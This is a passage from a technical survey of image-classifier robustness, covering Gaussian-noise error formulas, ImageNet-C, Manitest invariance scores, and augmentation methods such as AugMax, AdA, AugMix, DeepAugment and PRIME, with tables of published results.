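The theory again assumes that the boundary is nearly flat around each picture. Franceschi and colleagues fitted one constant on a simple linear classifier of handwritten digits, then used it to predict the robustness of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet pictures. The predictions were close for every type of noise in the family. On 8,000 pictures, the researchers also predicted fairly well how coarsely pixel values can be rounded before VGG-19 changes its label. Most pictures kept their label when the values were rounded to as few as 3 bits.

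A further test added noise only to nearly white pixels. Over 30,000 pictures, the ratio of random to worst-case robustness mostly stayed within the predicted range of ½√d to 2√d, but it exceeded the upper limit for some pictures with many white pixels. White pixels often belong to the background, so the noise probably missed the directions that most affect the network's output. Noise in these atypical directions made the network more robust than predicted, but a different pattern of noise could make it less robust than predicted.

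### From distance to severity

Neither Fawzi and colleagues nor Franceschi and colleagues measured accuracy on ImageNet-C. Their distances do, however, lead to a simple formula for error under Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random value with standard deviation s to each number in the picture. The movement along any fixed direction then also has standard deviation s, however many dimensions there are. With two classes and a flat boundary at distance r, the label changes when the movement towards the boundary exceeds r, so

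$$P(\text{label changes})=1-\Phi(r/s),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The square-root law is implicit here. The noise as a whole has a length of about s√d, so by the time s equals r, the noise is √d times as long as r.

The software library yamle includes an adapted copy of the benchmark's code, with the five values of s for ImageNet-sized pictures on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. As an illustration, the table applies the formula to a hypothetical picture with r = 0.2.

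| Severity | s | Typical length of the noise | r/s | Chance that the label changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 31 | 2.50 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 47 | 1.67 | 4.8% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 70 | 1.11 | 13.3% |
| 4 | 0.26 | 101 | 0.77 | 22.1% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 147 | 0.53 | 29.9% |

A change of length 0.2, spread evenly over the image, shifts each pixel value by about an eighth of one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. The noise at severity 5 is more than 700 times as long, yet it changes this model's label less than a third of the time.

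The same code uses smaller values of s for 32-pixel pictures, from 0.04 to 0.10. Gaussian noise per pixel is therefore two to four times as strong in ImageNet-C as in the CIFAR versions, which may partly explain why accuracy falls further on large pictures.

The choice of r = 0.2 comes from an example in Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They used the formula in reverse, to predict the distance to the nearest error from the error rate μ in noise:

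$$r=-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

When noise of s = 0.08 was added to a picture of a panda, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an optimiser found one at 0.189. But when the search allowed any wrong label, the optimiser found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024. A flat boundary that close would change the label of 38% of the noisy copies. The illustrative r of 0.2 may therefore be too large.

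Ford and colleagues repeated the comparison across test pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each picture, they found the noise level at which the network made errors 1% of the time, then searched for the nearest error. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to what a flat boundary predicts. The largest departures came from a network trained on worst-case perturbations, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted.

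The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a bound that holds for a boundary of any shape. If a network mislabels a fraction μ (below one half) of the copies of a picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, then at least half of those copies lie within $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. With s = 0.18 and 10% errors, that distance is 0.23, while the noise moves each copy about 70 from the clean picture. The inequality applies to the noisy copies, so it doesn't show that the clean picture is equally close to an error.

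Random tests can also miss a nearby error. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) found that the number of random draws needed to hit a single error may grow exponentially with dimension. The flat-boundary formula gives the same result. If the noise is ten times as long as r in 150,528 dimensions, the boundary, at distance r, is almost 39 standard deviations away, and no feasible number of draws would cross it.

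### Many classes and strong noise

The two-class formula cannot give an error above 50%, because noise pushes a picture away from a flat boundary as often as towards it. The standard ResNet-50 loses more than 60% of its correct answers under Gaussian noise, averaged over the five severities, so no value of r can reproduce its results. Compression in the benchmark's files may account for some of the loss.

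ImageNet has 999 wrong labels for every picture, and the regions of several may lie close to it. For a linear classifier with C classes, *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) gives the chance of keeping the label as a normal probability in C − 1 dimensions, one for each rival class. Suppose ten flat boundaries, all at right angles to one another, lie at distance r = 0.2 from a picture. The chance of keeping the label is then Φ(r/s)¹⁰. Going from one boundary to ten raises the chance of an error from 0.6% to 6% at severity 1, from 13% to 76% at severity 3, and from 30% to 97% at severity 5. The ten boundaries are invented, but having several boundaries nearby could make real networks lose accuracy much faster than the two-class table suggests.

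Strong noise may also carry a picture beyond the region where the boundary is nearly flat. Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula at 1% errors, and Franceschi and colleagues tested VGG-19 on their main family of noise at 1.5%. For a picture with r = 0.2, both error rates correspond to s of about 0.09, close to severity 1. The test with white pixels allowed 15% errors, which corresponds roughly to severity 3. The formula therefore has less support at the higher severities. The benchmark's code also clips values to between 0 and 1, so a black pixel can only get brighter, and strong noise is no longer independent of the picture.

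### Corruptions that do not point in random directions

For most corruption types, the assumption of random directions does not hold. The contrast corruption moves every pixel a fixed proportion of the way towards the picture's average colour. Like defocus blur and JPEG compression, it is fully determined by the picture and the severity. Fog adds a random pattern, but the pattern is smooth and the same in all three colour channels. Elastic distortion moves parts of the picture around, and such geometric changes need a different measure of size.

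The length of such a change doesn't reliably predict how much accuracy falls. Brightening, as noted earlier, alters pixels more than Gaussian noise does but reduces accuracy far less. According to PSNR measurements by Becker and colleagues, defocus blur at severity 3 makes a change about half as long as Gaussian noise does. Halving s at that severity would cut the error in the two-class illustration from 13% to about 1%, but blur lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by 37 points on average. Blur evidently changes images in directions to which the network is unusually sensitive.

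Training on noise is a more direct test. Ford and colleagues found that it increased both the average distance to the boundary and the amount of Gaussian noise networks could tolerate. If distance to the boundary were all that mattered, accuracy should have risen on every corruption. The table shows their results for InceptionV3, an ImageNet network, trained with and without noise of up to s = 0.4, as per cent accuracy averaged over the five severities. They tested it on pictures corrupted in memory and on the benchmark's published JPEG files.

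| Corruption | Standard, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Standard, published files | Noise-trained, published files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

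When corruptions were applied in memory, noise training raised accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points but lowered it by 6 on both fog and contrast. The loss grew with severity, from 2 points on fog at severity 1 to 11 at severity 5. Losses were larger on CIFAR-10-C, whose files have no JPEG compression. Training there with noise of up to s = 0.1 raised accuracy on shot noise from 59.3% to 91.8% but lowered accuracy on contrast at severity 5 from 85.7% to 19.4%.

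On ImageNet's published files, most of the gain on noise disappears, and so does the average harm on fog and contrast. At severity 5 of Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 57% on pictures corrupted in memory and 10% on the published files, though a person can hardly see the difference between the two sets. JPEG compression alters the fine pattern of the noise, and the network had learned to cope with the unaltered pattern. Geirhos and colleagues found a similar failure when they trained on one kind of noise and tested on another. A gain from noise training on ImageNet-C is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version of the pictures it used.

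## Measuring invariance and training on the worst transformation

Sliding a picture sideways by a few pixels can change most of its pixel values, yet a person hardly notices. Euclidean length, which works for noise, is therefore a poor measure of shifts, rotations and changes of scale. In 2015 and 2016, Fawzi, Frossard and their co-authors developed a better measure for these changes and a training method based on the most harmful ones. They did not test noise, blur or weather. Two groups applied the worst-case idea to common corruptions in 2021.

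### Invariance as the shortest path to a new label

Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, asked how far one must transform a picture before a classifier changes the label it assigns. They considered shifts, rotations, changes of scale, and similarity transformations, which combine all three and have four parameters.

It is hard to define "how far" a picture has been transformed. Pixels of shift and degrees of rotation have different units, so adding them up makes little sense. Measuring the pixel distance between the original and transformed pictures doesn't work either. If a white bar on a black background moves just far enough to clear its old position, the pixel distance is the same as if it had moved to the far side of the picture and turned, because the old and new bars don't overlap in either case. A classifier that still recognises the bar after the larger move is more robust than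 one that recognises it only after the smaller move, but pixel distance doesn't capture the difference.

Fawzi and Frossard instead transform the picture gradually and add up the small pixel changes along the way. If $\gamma(t)$ is a path of transformations, with t running from 0 to 1, its length is

$$L(\gamma)=\int_0^1\left\|\frac{d}{dt}I_{\gamma(t)}\right\|dt,$$

where $I_{\gamma(t)}$ is the picture at stage t. The distance $d(e,\tau)$ from no transformation, e, to a transformation τ is the length of the shortest path between them. The invariance score of a classifier f on a picture I is then

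$$\Delta(I;f)=\min_{\tau}\frac{d(e,\tau)}{\|I\|}\quad\text{such that } f(I_\tau)\neq f(I).$$

A score of 1 means that the shortest path to a new label is as long as the Euclidean length of the picture, and higher scores mean more invariance. Like the distance r to the decision boundary, the score measures the worst case. The classifier's overall score is the average over many pictures.

Manitest finds the shortest path with an algorithm called Fast Marching, which it runs on a grid of transformations with steps of half a pixel, 9 degrees and 0.1 in scale. The search starts at the untransformed picture and visits grid points in order of their distance from it. At each point it transforms the picture and runs the classifier. If the label has changed, the search ends, because it has already tried every closer point. Otherwise it updates the distances to the neighbouring points and continues.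 The method resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, except that a path may pass between grid points. The distances are approximate, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so the method suits only transformations with a few parameters, such as the six of an affine transformation (which adds stretching and shearing).

Fawzi and Frossard compared four classifiers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Two were support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary to leave a wide gap between classes. The linear SVM's boundary is flat, while the RBF SVM's can curve. The other two were a small convolutional network and a scattering classifier, whose fixed filters make it stable under small deformations.

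| | Linear SVM | RBF SVM | Convolutional network | Scattering classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 8.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Invariance to shifts | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Invariance to rotation and scale | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Invariance to similarity transformations | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 |

Every classifier scores lowest on similarity transformations, because a smaller transformation can change the label when more kinds of movement are allowed. The network and the scattering classifier have almost the same test error, but the scattering classifier tolerates noticeably larger shifts.

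Fawzi and Frossard added randomly transformed digits to the SVMs' training data, with shifts of up to 3 pixels, scales from 0.7 to 1.3 and rotations of up to about 11 degrees. This raised the RBF SVM's score for similarity transformations by around 50%, putting it above the convolutional network and level with the scattering classifier. The comparison with the network was uneven because the network had no augmented data. Still, by training on transformed examples, the SVM gained an invariance that isn't built into its design. The training and test transformations came from the same family, so the experiment doesn't show whether such learning extends to unfamiliar changes.

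On CIFAR-10, networks with one, two and three layers had test errors of 35.6%, 25.0% and 22.7%. Invariance rose with depth for all three families of transformation. Adding the third layer reduced the error by only 2.3 points but raised invariance strongly. Invariance scores were much lower than on MNIST, and a hardly visible transformation was enough to change the three-layer network's label for a typical picture. The tests filled the gap left by a shifted picture with black, which matches the background of a handwritten digit but gives a photograph a dark edge. That edge may have caused some of the label changes.

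### Average robustness and the failures it hides

Manitest finds the nearest failure but does not measure how common failures are. Fawzi and Frossard (2016), in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*, turned to the average case. A nuisance variable is anything that alters a picture without altering its correct label. They draw a transformation θ at random, with small ones more likely than large ones, and average the classifier's confidence in the correct label $\ell(x)$:

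$$\mu(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[p\big(\ell(x)\mid T_\theta x\big)\right].$$

Averaging μ over many pictures gives a robustness score between 0 and 1. The table shows the results for a one-layer network on MNIST under affine transformations of three strengths.

| Network | Test error (%) | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.26 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| With dropout | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
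| With augmentation | 1.04 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| With a spatial transformer | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.52 |

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, cut the test error by almost a third and left robustness unchanged. Augmentation, which here meant slightly shifting 10% of the training pictures, helped more as the transformations grew stronger. Assuming the baseline's confidence on clean digits was close to 1, augmentation restored about 30% of the lost confidence under mild transformations, 38% under medium ones and 20% under severe ones. The modifications may have been added on top of one another, in which case the gain from augmentation is up to 0.01 smaller. A spatial transformer is a small extra network that estimates how a picture should be repositioned and corrects it before classification. It did best at every strength, though it was also trained on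 augmented data.

A network can score well on average and still make obvious mistakes. A two-layer network with a spatial transformer scored 0.96 under mild transformations. Fawzi and Frossard then used a random walk that favours likely transformations on which the network has low confidence, and soon found small changes that made the network classify a 2 as a 7, an 8 or a 3. Similar searches on a face-recognition network found that a few small black rectangles could change the identity it assigned, often when one covered the nose.

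In the same paper, Fawzi and Frossard tested four ImageNet networks on smooth local distortions and reported scores of 0.62 to 0.68, which they take as a sign of only mild robustness. That conclusion is hard to check because they don't give the networks' confidence on undistorted pictures. VGG-19, which scored 0.68, mislabels more than a quarter of clean ImageNet pictures, so the distortions may have had little effect on it. The test also used only 200 pictures, so the paper's general error bound guarantees each score only to within about 0.10 at 95% confidence, a margin larger than the differences between the networks.

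### Training on the most harmful transformation

If a few transformations cause most of the errors, much of random augmentation is wasted on harmless ones. Fawzi, Samulowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Data Augmentation for Image Classification*, illustrate this with two training images, one of a vertical line and one of a horizontal line. A simple classifier adds up the pixels where the vertical line lies, subtracts those where the horizontal line lies, and labels the image "vertical" if the total is positive.

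Sliding the vertical line up or down barely changes the total, because most of the line still covers the same pixels. Sliding it sideways moves it off nearly all of them, so the total drops sharply. Sideways shifts of the vertical line are therefore useful training examples, while the classifier learns almost nothing from up-and-down shifts. For the horizontal line, the reverse is true. The best transformation depends on both the picture and the current classifier, so it cannot be fixed in advance.

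Their method looks for the small transformation that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible. The loss ℓ is the quantity that training tries to reduce, and it is high when the classifier gives the correct label y little confidence. For a picture I, the problem is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \ell\big(y,\Phi(I_\theta)\big)\quad\text{such that } |\theta_i|\le L \text{ for every } i,$$

where Φ is the network and θ holds the six parameters of an affine transformation. The limit L keeps the change small enough to preserve the correct label. A direct solution is impractical because the loss of a neural network is a complicated function of θ, so the method proceeds in small steps:

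1. Start with no transformation, θ = 0.
2. Calculate the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each of the six parameters changes.
3. Treat the loss as a straight-line function near the current θ, and choose the step Δθ that maximises $g^\top\Delta\theta$ with no parameter moving by more than 0.05. This is a linear program in six variables.
4. Apply the step and repeat from the second stage, for five steps in all, so that no parameter exceeds L = 0.25.

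Fawzi and colleagues used a general-purpose solver for the linear program, but the signs of the gradient are enough to find the solution. Each parameter moves by the full 0.05 in whichever direction raises the loss.

The network first trains on ordinary pictures. In a second phase, it trains on the worst-case version of each selected picture with probability 0.3 and on the original otherwise. The search for the worst case uses the network's current weights, so the harmful transformations change as the network improves. Each transformed picture requires five extra gradient calculations.

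For MNIST, the researchers kept only 5,000 of the 60,000 training digits to simulate a shortage of data. Small-NORB contains pictures of three-dimensional objects in five categories. The random scheme in the table used the same procedure and limit L, but with randomly chosen transformations.

| Augmentation | MNIST error (%) | Small-NORB error (%) | MNIST invariance | Small-NORB invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
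| None | 1.84 | 6.80 | 1.62 | 0.26 |
| Random | 1.58 | 6.49 | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| Worst-case | 1.03 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 0.36 |

Random augmentation removed 14% of the errors on MNIST and 5% on Small-NORB, while worst-case augmentation removed 44% and 41%. With random augmentation, the MNIST error settled at about 1.5% quite early in training, but with worst-case augmentation it kept falling. Raising the share of worst-case pictures above the standard 30% reduced the error further.

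AlignMNIST, which learns realistic deformations separately for each class of digit, did better than worst-case training on MNIST, with an error of 0.84%. InfiMNIST, which uses deformations specific to digits, had an error of 1.04%, which differs from that of worst-case training by one digit in 10,000. Worst-case training has the advantage of needing only generic affine transformations.

The invariance columns give Manitest scores for similarity transformations, which rose by 22% on MNIST and 38% on Small-NORB. Some rise was to be expected, since similarity transformations are a subset of the affine ones used in training, and both the score and the training method target the worst case. The evidence is also narrow, because both datasets are small and simple and the paper gives single figures with no spread between training runs. Its error rates are for ordinary test pictures, so they measure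 better generalisation rather than recovery of accuracy lost to corruption.

### From geometry to common corruptions

The argument for extending the method to corruptions is that a network that handles the most harmful picture in a set handles all the others too. If $\mathcal C(x)$ is the set of altered versions of a picture x, the average loss over any mixture of them cannot exceed the maximum:

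$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\ell(y,\Phi(x'))\right]\le\max_{x'\in\mathcal C(x)}\ell\big(y,\Phi(x')\big).$$

The bound helps only if the set of transformations includes changes similar to the test corruptions and the network can make the maximum small. Affine transformations alone do not resemble fog or noise. If some transformations leave pictures too damaged to recognise, training on the worst of them may teach the network little.

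Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *AugMax*, applied the search to AugMix, a method that blends a picture with several randomly transformed copies of itself. AugMax still picks the transformations at random but searches for blending weights that raise the loss. It adjusts the weights according to the signs of the gradient, much as the affine method does, for up to five steps on ImageNet and ten on CIFAR. The search stops as soon as the network mislabels the blend, so it may not find the worst possible one.

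AugMax also includes a change to the network called DuBIN, which keeps separate statistics for clean and blended pictures and rescales half of the network's internal features separately for each picture. The table gives accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 networks. The shares of lost accuracy restored were calculated from the published figures. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Test set | Standard, clean | Standard, corrupted | AugMix, corrupted | AugMax, corrupted | Share restored, AugMix | Share restored, AugMax |
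|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 95.6 | 74.8 | 89.5 | 90.4 | 71% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 78.0 | 48.5 | 62.7 | 65.8 | 48% | 59% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 61.6 | 23.9 | 36.9 | 38.7 | 34% | 39% |
| ImageNet-C | 69.8 | 30.9 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 9% | 11% |

Most of the restored accuracy comes from AugMix's random blending, and the worst-case search adds less. On full ImageNet, the search adds only 0.4 points, while accuracy on clean images falls by another 0.4. With ResNeXt29, the highest-capacity network in the comparison, it adds 3.0 points over AugMix on CIFAR-10-C and 3.5 on CIFAR-100-C.

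Part of the gain is due to DuBIN. On the WRN40-2 network, AugMax with DuBIN beat AugMix without it by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.8 on CIFAR-100-C. When AugMix also had DuBIN, the advantage shrank to 0.9 and 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues also appear to have chosen the weight of their consistency loss by its results on CIFAR-10-C, the test set itself, rather than on the extra corruption types that the benchmark supplies for tuning. This could slightly inflate their reported accuracy.

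One pass through ImageNet on a single graphics processor took 2,669 seconds with standard training, 3,622 with AugMix and 5,264 with AugMax. Over the 90 passes of a full training run, AugMax takes about 41 hours longer than AugMix. Conventional adversarial training on pixels took 37,162 seconds per pass, about seven times as long as AugMax.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much of the augmentation to optimise, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100.

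| What the search controls | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation (standard training) | 78.0 | 48.5 |
| Nothing (AugMix) | 78.2 | 62.7 |
| Blending weights (AugMax) | 78.5 | 64.0 |
| Strengths of the transformations | 72.4 | 56.9 |
| Strengths and blending weights, plus an added spatial attack | 56.6 | 38.7 |

The most thorough search produced a network almost 10 points worse on corrupted pictures than one given standard training. That search also included an attack that warps the picture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of optimising more parameters. But even optimising the strengths alone did worse than choosing them at random. Searching for the worst case did help when it was confined to the blending weights and the rest of the augmentation stayed random.

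### Searching through the weights of an image network

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdA, a method that passes each training picture through a second network that outputs a picture, such as one designed to sharpen or compress images. Slightly changing that network's weights distorts its output. AdA searches for the weight changes that make the picture hardest for the classifier, again using the signs of the gradient. The sharpening network, EDSR, has about 1.4 million weights, so the search space is much larger than the affine method's six numbers.

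AdA limits how much it distorts an image in two ways. In the main CIFAR-10 setting, it can change the weights in each layer by at most 1.5% of their norm. If the output's structural similarity to the clean image is still too low, AdA blends some of the clean image back in.

Calian and colleagues compared AdA with AugMix and DeepAugment. Like AdA, DeepAugment distorts pictures by altering an image network, but its changes are random and hand-designed. All the classifiers were ResNet-50s. AdA uses EDSR for CIFAR-10 and four image networks together for ImageNet. The last column is calculated from the published errors for each corruption type.

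| Training | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) | ImageNet clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C mCE | Share restored, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.2 | 29.4 | 74.9 | 82.4 | – |
| AdA | 93.4 | 15.5 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 14% |
| AugMix | 96.1 | 12.3 | 74.3 | 77.1 | 11% |
| DeepAugment | 92.6 | 11.9 | 72.3 | 73.0 | 21% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 95.4 | 8.0 | 71.6 | 70.1 | 27% |
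| All three | 94.9 | 7.8 | 69.3 | 62.9 | 40% |

On its own, AdA beats AugMix on ImageNet-C but loses to it on CIFAR-10-C, and it loses to DeepAugment on both. On CIFAR-10-C, adding AdA to the other two methods lowers the error by just 0.16 points and costs half a point of clean accuracy. (The shares restored on CIFAR-10-C would be misleadingly high, because the standard network there is unusually weak on clean pictures.)

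The gain on ImageNet-C is larger but uneven. Adding AdA to DeepAugment and AugMix lowers the average error from 54.1% to 49.1%, and nearly three-quarters of that improvement comes from two of the 15 corruption types. The error falls from 64.2% to 36.3% on pixelation and from 72.0% to 45.4% on JPEG compression. Without AdA, the combination does worse on JPEG compression than standard training, which has an error of 55.9%. AdA may help most with these two types because one of its image networks was built to sharpen low-resolution images and another to compress images. On fog, AdA raises the error from 37.5% to 41.0%.

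AdA also requires a lot of computation and memory. Each worst-case picture takes ten rounds of calculation through both networks on CIFAR-10, or three on ImageNet, and needs its own set of altered weights, which must be held in memory. To keep ImageNet training manageable, Calian and colleagues shrank the training pictures to 128 by 128 pixels, so it is risky to compare their results with those of networks trained at full size. They report no training times.

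The search is essential to AdA. Changing EDSR's weights at random within the same limits gave an error of 28.4% on CIFAR-10-C, hardly better than standard training. Two steps of the search lowered the error to 17.9% and four to 14.9%, but further steps did not help. The random changes probably did little because a short random step in 1.4 million dimensions mostly misses the directions to which the classifier is sensitive, which is also the reason for the square-root law for noise. But random changes can do better than optimised ones if they are large and varied enough. DeepAugment alters its image networks at random by much larger amounts and reaches 11.9% without any search.

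## How AugMix, DeepAugment and PRIME build their training images

AugMix, DeepAugment and PRIME distort training images at random instead of searching for the worst-case distortion. A network learns little from random distortions unless they are varied, and each method varies them differently. AugMix uses a short list of ordinary image edits, DeepAugment passes images through damaged neural networks, and PRIME uses formulas for filtering, warping and recolouring.

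### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) applies short chains of edits, such as small rotations, to an image and averages the results. A single edit adds little variety, and although a long chain adds more, the picture soon stops looking like a photograph.

Their edits include rotating, shifting, shearing, posterising (reducing the number of brightness levels) and solarising (inverting the bright pixels). They took the list from an earlier method, AutoAugment, and removed the edits that overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of brightness and contrast. AugMix treats each picture x in three steps:

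1. It builds three chains, each applying one to three randomly chosen edits to x at random strengths.
2. It averages the three results with random weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which at the default setting makes every such combination equally likely.
3. It blends this average with the original, using a random share m between 0 and 1:

$$x_{\text{augmix}}=m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

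On average, the original supplies half of the finished picture.

AugMix makes two such blends of every picture and adds a consistency loss, which penalises the network for classifying the three versions differently. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be the class probabilities that the network assigns to the original and the two blends, and let M be their average. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L(p_0,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p_0;p_1;p_2),\qquad \mathrm{JS}=\tfrac13\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,M).$$

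Here $\mathcal L$ is the usual loss for the correct label y, λ is the weight of the penalty, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The KL term is zero when a prediction equals the average M and grows as the two differ more.

Suppose there are only two classes, and the network gives "frog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and the first blend but 0.3 for the second. M is then 0.7 and the divergence is 0.19. The divergence would be zero if all three probabilities were equal, even if they were wrong. The first term, which is computed only from the original picture, trains the network to choose the correct class.

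The divergence has an upper bound, so one badly distorted blend cannot make it arbitrarily large. Hendrycks and colleagues give the bound as the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 6.9 for ImageNet. A tighter bound is ln 3, or about 1.1, because the divergence measures how much information a predicted label gives about which of three images it came from.

AugMix's mixing and its consistency loss both reduce error. On CIFAR-10-C, one random chain per picture cut a Wide ResNet's error from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding the consistency loss gave 14.7%, mixing without the loss gave 13.1%, and using both gave 11.2%. More mixing does not always help, since the error rose to 13.3% when Hendrycks and colleagues added Mixup, which blends pictures of different objects.

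### DeepAugment

DeepAugment, described in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020), distorts pictures with two image-to-image networks, the sharpening network EDSR and the compression network CAE. An intact network returns something close to its input, so DeepAugment damages the network first. The resulting picture has odd colours, smears and textures, but its content is usually still visible.

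Some of the damaging operations alter the network's weights, for example by setting some to zero, reversing their signs or transposing them. Others alter the signal as it passes from layer to layer. In the published pseudocode, each new picture has a 5% chance of triggering a new set of weight changes, so one damaged network processes about 20 pictures in a row. The changes to the signal are new for every picture. The researchers wrote the list of operations by hand and did not tune it.

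DeepAugment generates its distorted images before training starts. Passing a whole batch through one network with altered weights during training would apply the same weight changes to every image in the batch, so DeepAugment processes images one at a time and saves the results to disk. For ImageNet, this produces two distorted copies of the training set, or about 2.6 million extra images. The classifier trains on these and the originals, so every pass includes the same two distorted versions of each image.

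A variant called Noise2Net avoids the storage. It replaces EDSR and CAE with a small untrained network whose weights are random. Each of its four blocks computes

$$x+\varepsilon\,f_\Theta(x),$$

where $f_\Theta$ is a stack of random filters and ε, drawn between 0.375 and 0.75, sets the strength. A technique called grouped convolution gives every picture in a batch its own filters, so Noise2Net can run during training. On the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R, the classifier's error was 57.6% with Noise2Net and 57.8% with EDSR and CAE. At least on that test, then, the trained image networks contributed nothing that random filters could not.

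### PRIME's argument

Modas and colleagues objected that elaborate pipelines make it hard to tell which ingredient matters. They started from a model of corruptions and derived the augmentation from it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Common corruptions degrade a picture but preserve its meaning.
2. Filtering, warping and recolouring, applied in sequence and averaged, can produce most such changes.
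3. Among all ways of drawing these transformations at random with a given strength, the one with maximum entropy has the least bias.
4. A network trained on such samples becomes robust to corruptions it has never seen.

A simpler approach would be to remove whatever the corruptions damage. In *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, Modas (2022) considers training on images without fine detail or without colour, so that a network cannot depend on either. Modas concludes that this may not protect against every corruption, and therefore turns to augmentation.

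Premise 1 holds almost by definition, although at severity 5 the damage often hides the object. Premise 2 takes a precise form. Write ω for a random filter, τ for a random warp and γ for a random recolouring. The model contains every picture of the form

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\; g^i_1\circ\cdots\circ g^i_m(x),\qquad g^i_j\in\{\omega,\tau,\gamma\},$$

which is a weighted sum of n chains with m transformations each.

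Modas and colleagues support the premise with examples. Averaging a picture with two filtered copies of itself can produce an image that looks like fog, and averaging two warped copies can produce one that looks like glass blur. They picked these examples to show what is possible, so the examples don't show how often random draws resemble a corruption.

When PRIME's three primitives are applied to a plain grey picture, a filter multiplies it by a constant (except near the edges), a warp leaves it unchanged, and recolouring turns it into another plain picture. Chaining or averaging them also gives a plain picture, whereas Gaussian noise would make it speckled and fog would make it patchy. PRIME can therefore imitate these corruptions only by exaggerating variations that a photograph already contains. Modas and colleagues mention that random noise would be easy to add as a fourth primitive.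 They left it out because, in their reading, most corruption benchmarks forbid additive noise in training, though the 2019 rules for ImageNet-C do allow uniform noise.

Some of PRIME's transformations overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C. AugMix excludes brightness changes because ImageNet-C tests them, but a PRIME filter brightens a picture when its random weights add up to a positive number. PRIME's filters can also include small blurs. PRIME follows the rule against training on the test corruptions because it never runs the benchmark's own algorithms, but some of those corruptions are more similar to its training transformations than to AugMix's.

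All three primitives have a parameter K for smoothness and a parameter σ for strength. At σ = 0 they leave the picture unchanged.

| Primitive | What K sets | K, ImageNet | Greatest σ, ImageNet | K, CIFAR | Greatest σ, CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | Width of the filter in pixels | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Spatial | Finest ripple in the warp | 500 | computed from K | 100 | computed from K |
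| Colour | Finest ripple in the colour curve | 500 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.01 |

A larger K makes the warp or colour curve less smooth. For the filter, a larger K gives finer control over which scales of detail it strengthens or weakens.

### The spectral primitive and the maximum-entropy argument

The spectral primitive replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours:

$$\omega(x)=x*(\delta+\omega').$$

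The star stands for convolution, which applies the same weights at every position. The filter δ returns the picture unchanged, and ω′ is a K-by-K grid of random weights (nine when K = 3), each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Depending on the weights, the resulting filter may blur or sharpen the picture, pick out edges or change its brightness.

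The Gaussian weights follow from premise 3. The entropy of a random quantity with probability density p is

$$h(p)=-\int p(w)\ln p(w)\,dw,$$

and it is higher when the probability is more evenly spread. Without a limit on strength, the spread could grow for ever. Modas and colleagues therefore fix the expected energy of the filter, the sum of its squared weights, at N σ², where N = K² is the number of weights. Three steps then lead to the distribution with the highest entropy:

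1. The entropy of all N weights together cannot exceed the sum of their separate entropies, and it equals that sum only if the weights are independent.
2. A single weight with mean square $s_i^2$ has an entropy of at most $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\,s_i^2)$. Only a Gaussian with mean 0 reaches this value.
3. The sum of these terms, with the total of the $s_i^2$ fixed at Nσ², is largest when all the $s_i^2$ are equal. The logarithm flattens as it rises, so moving energy from a strong weight to a weak one always gains more entropy than it loses.

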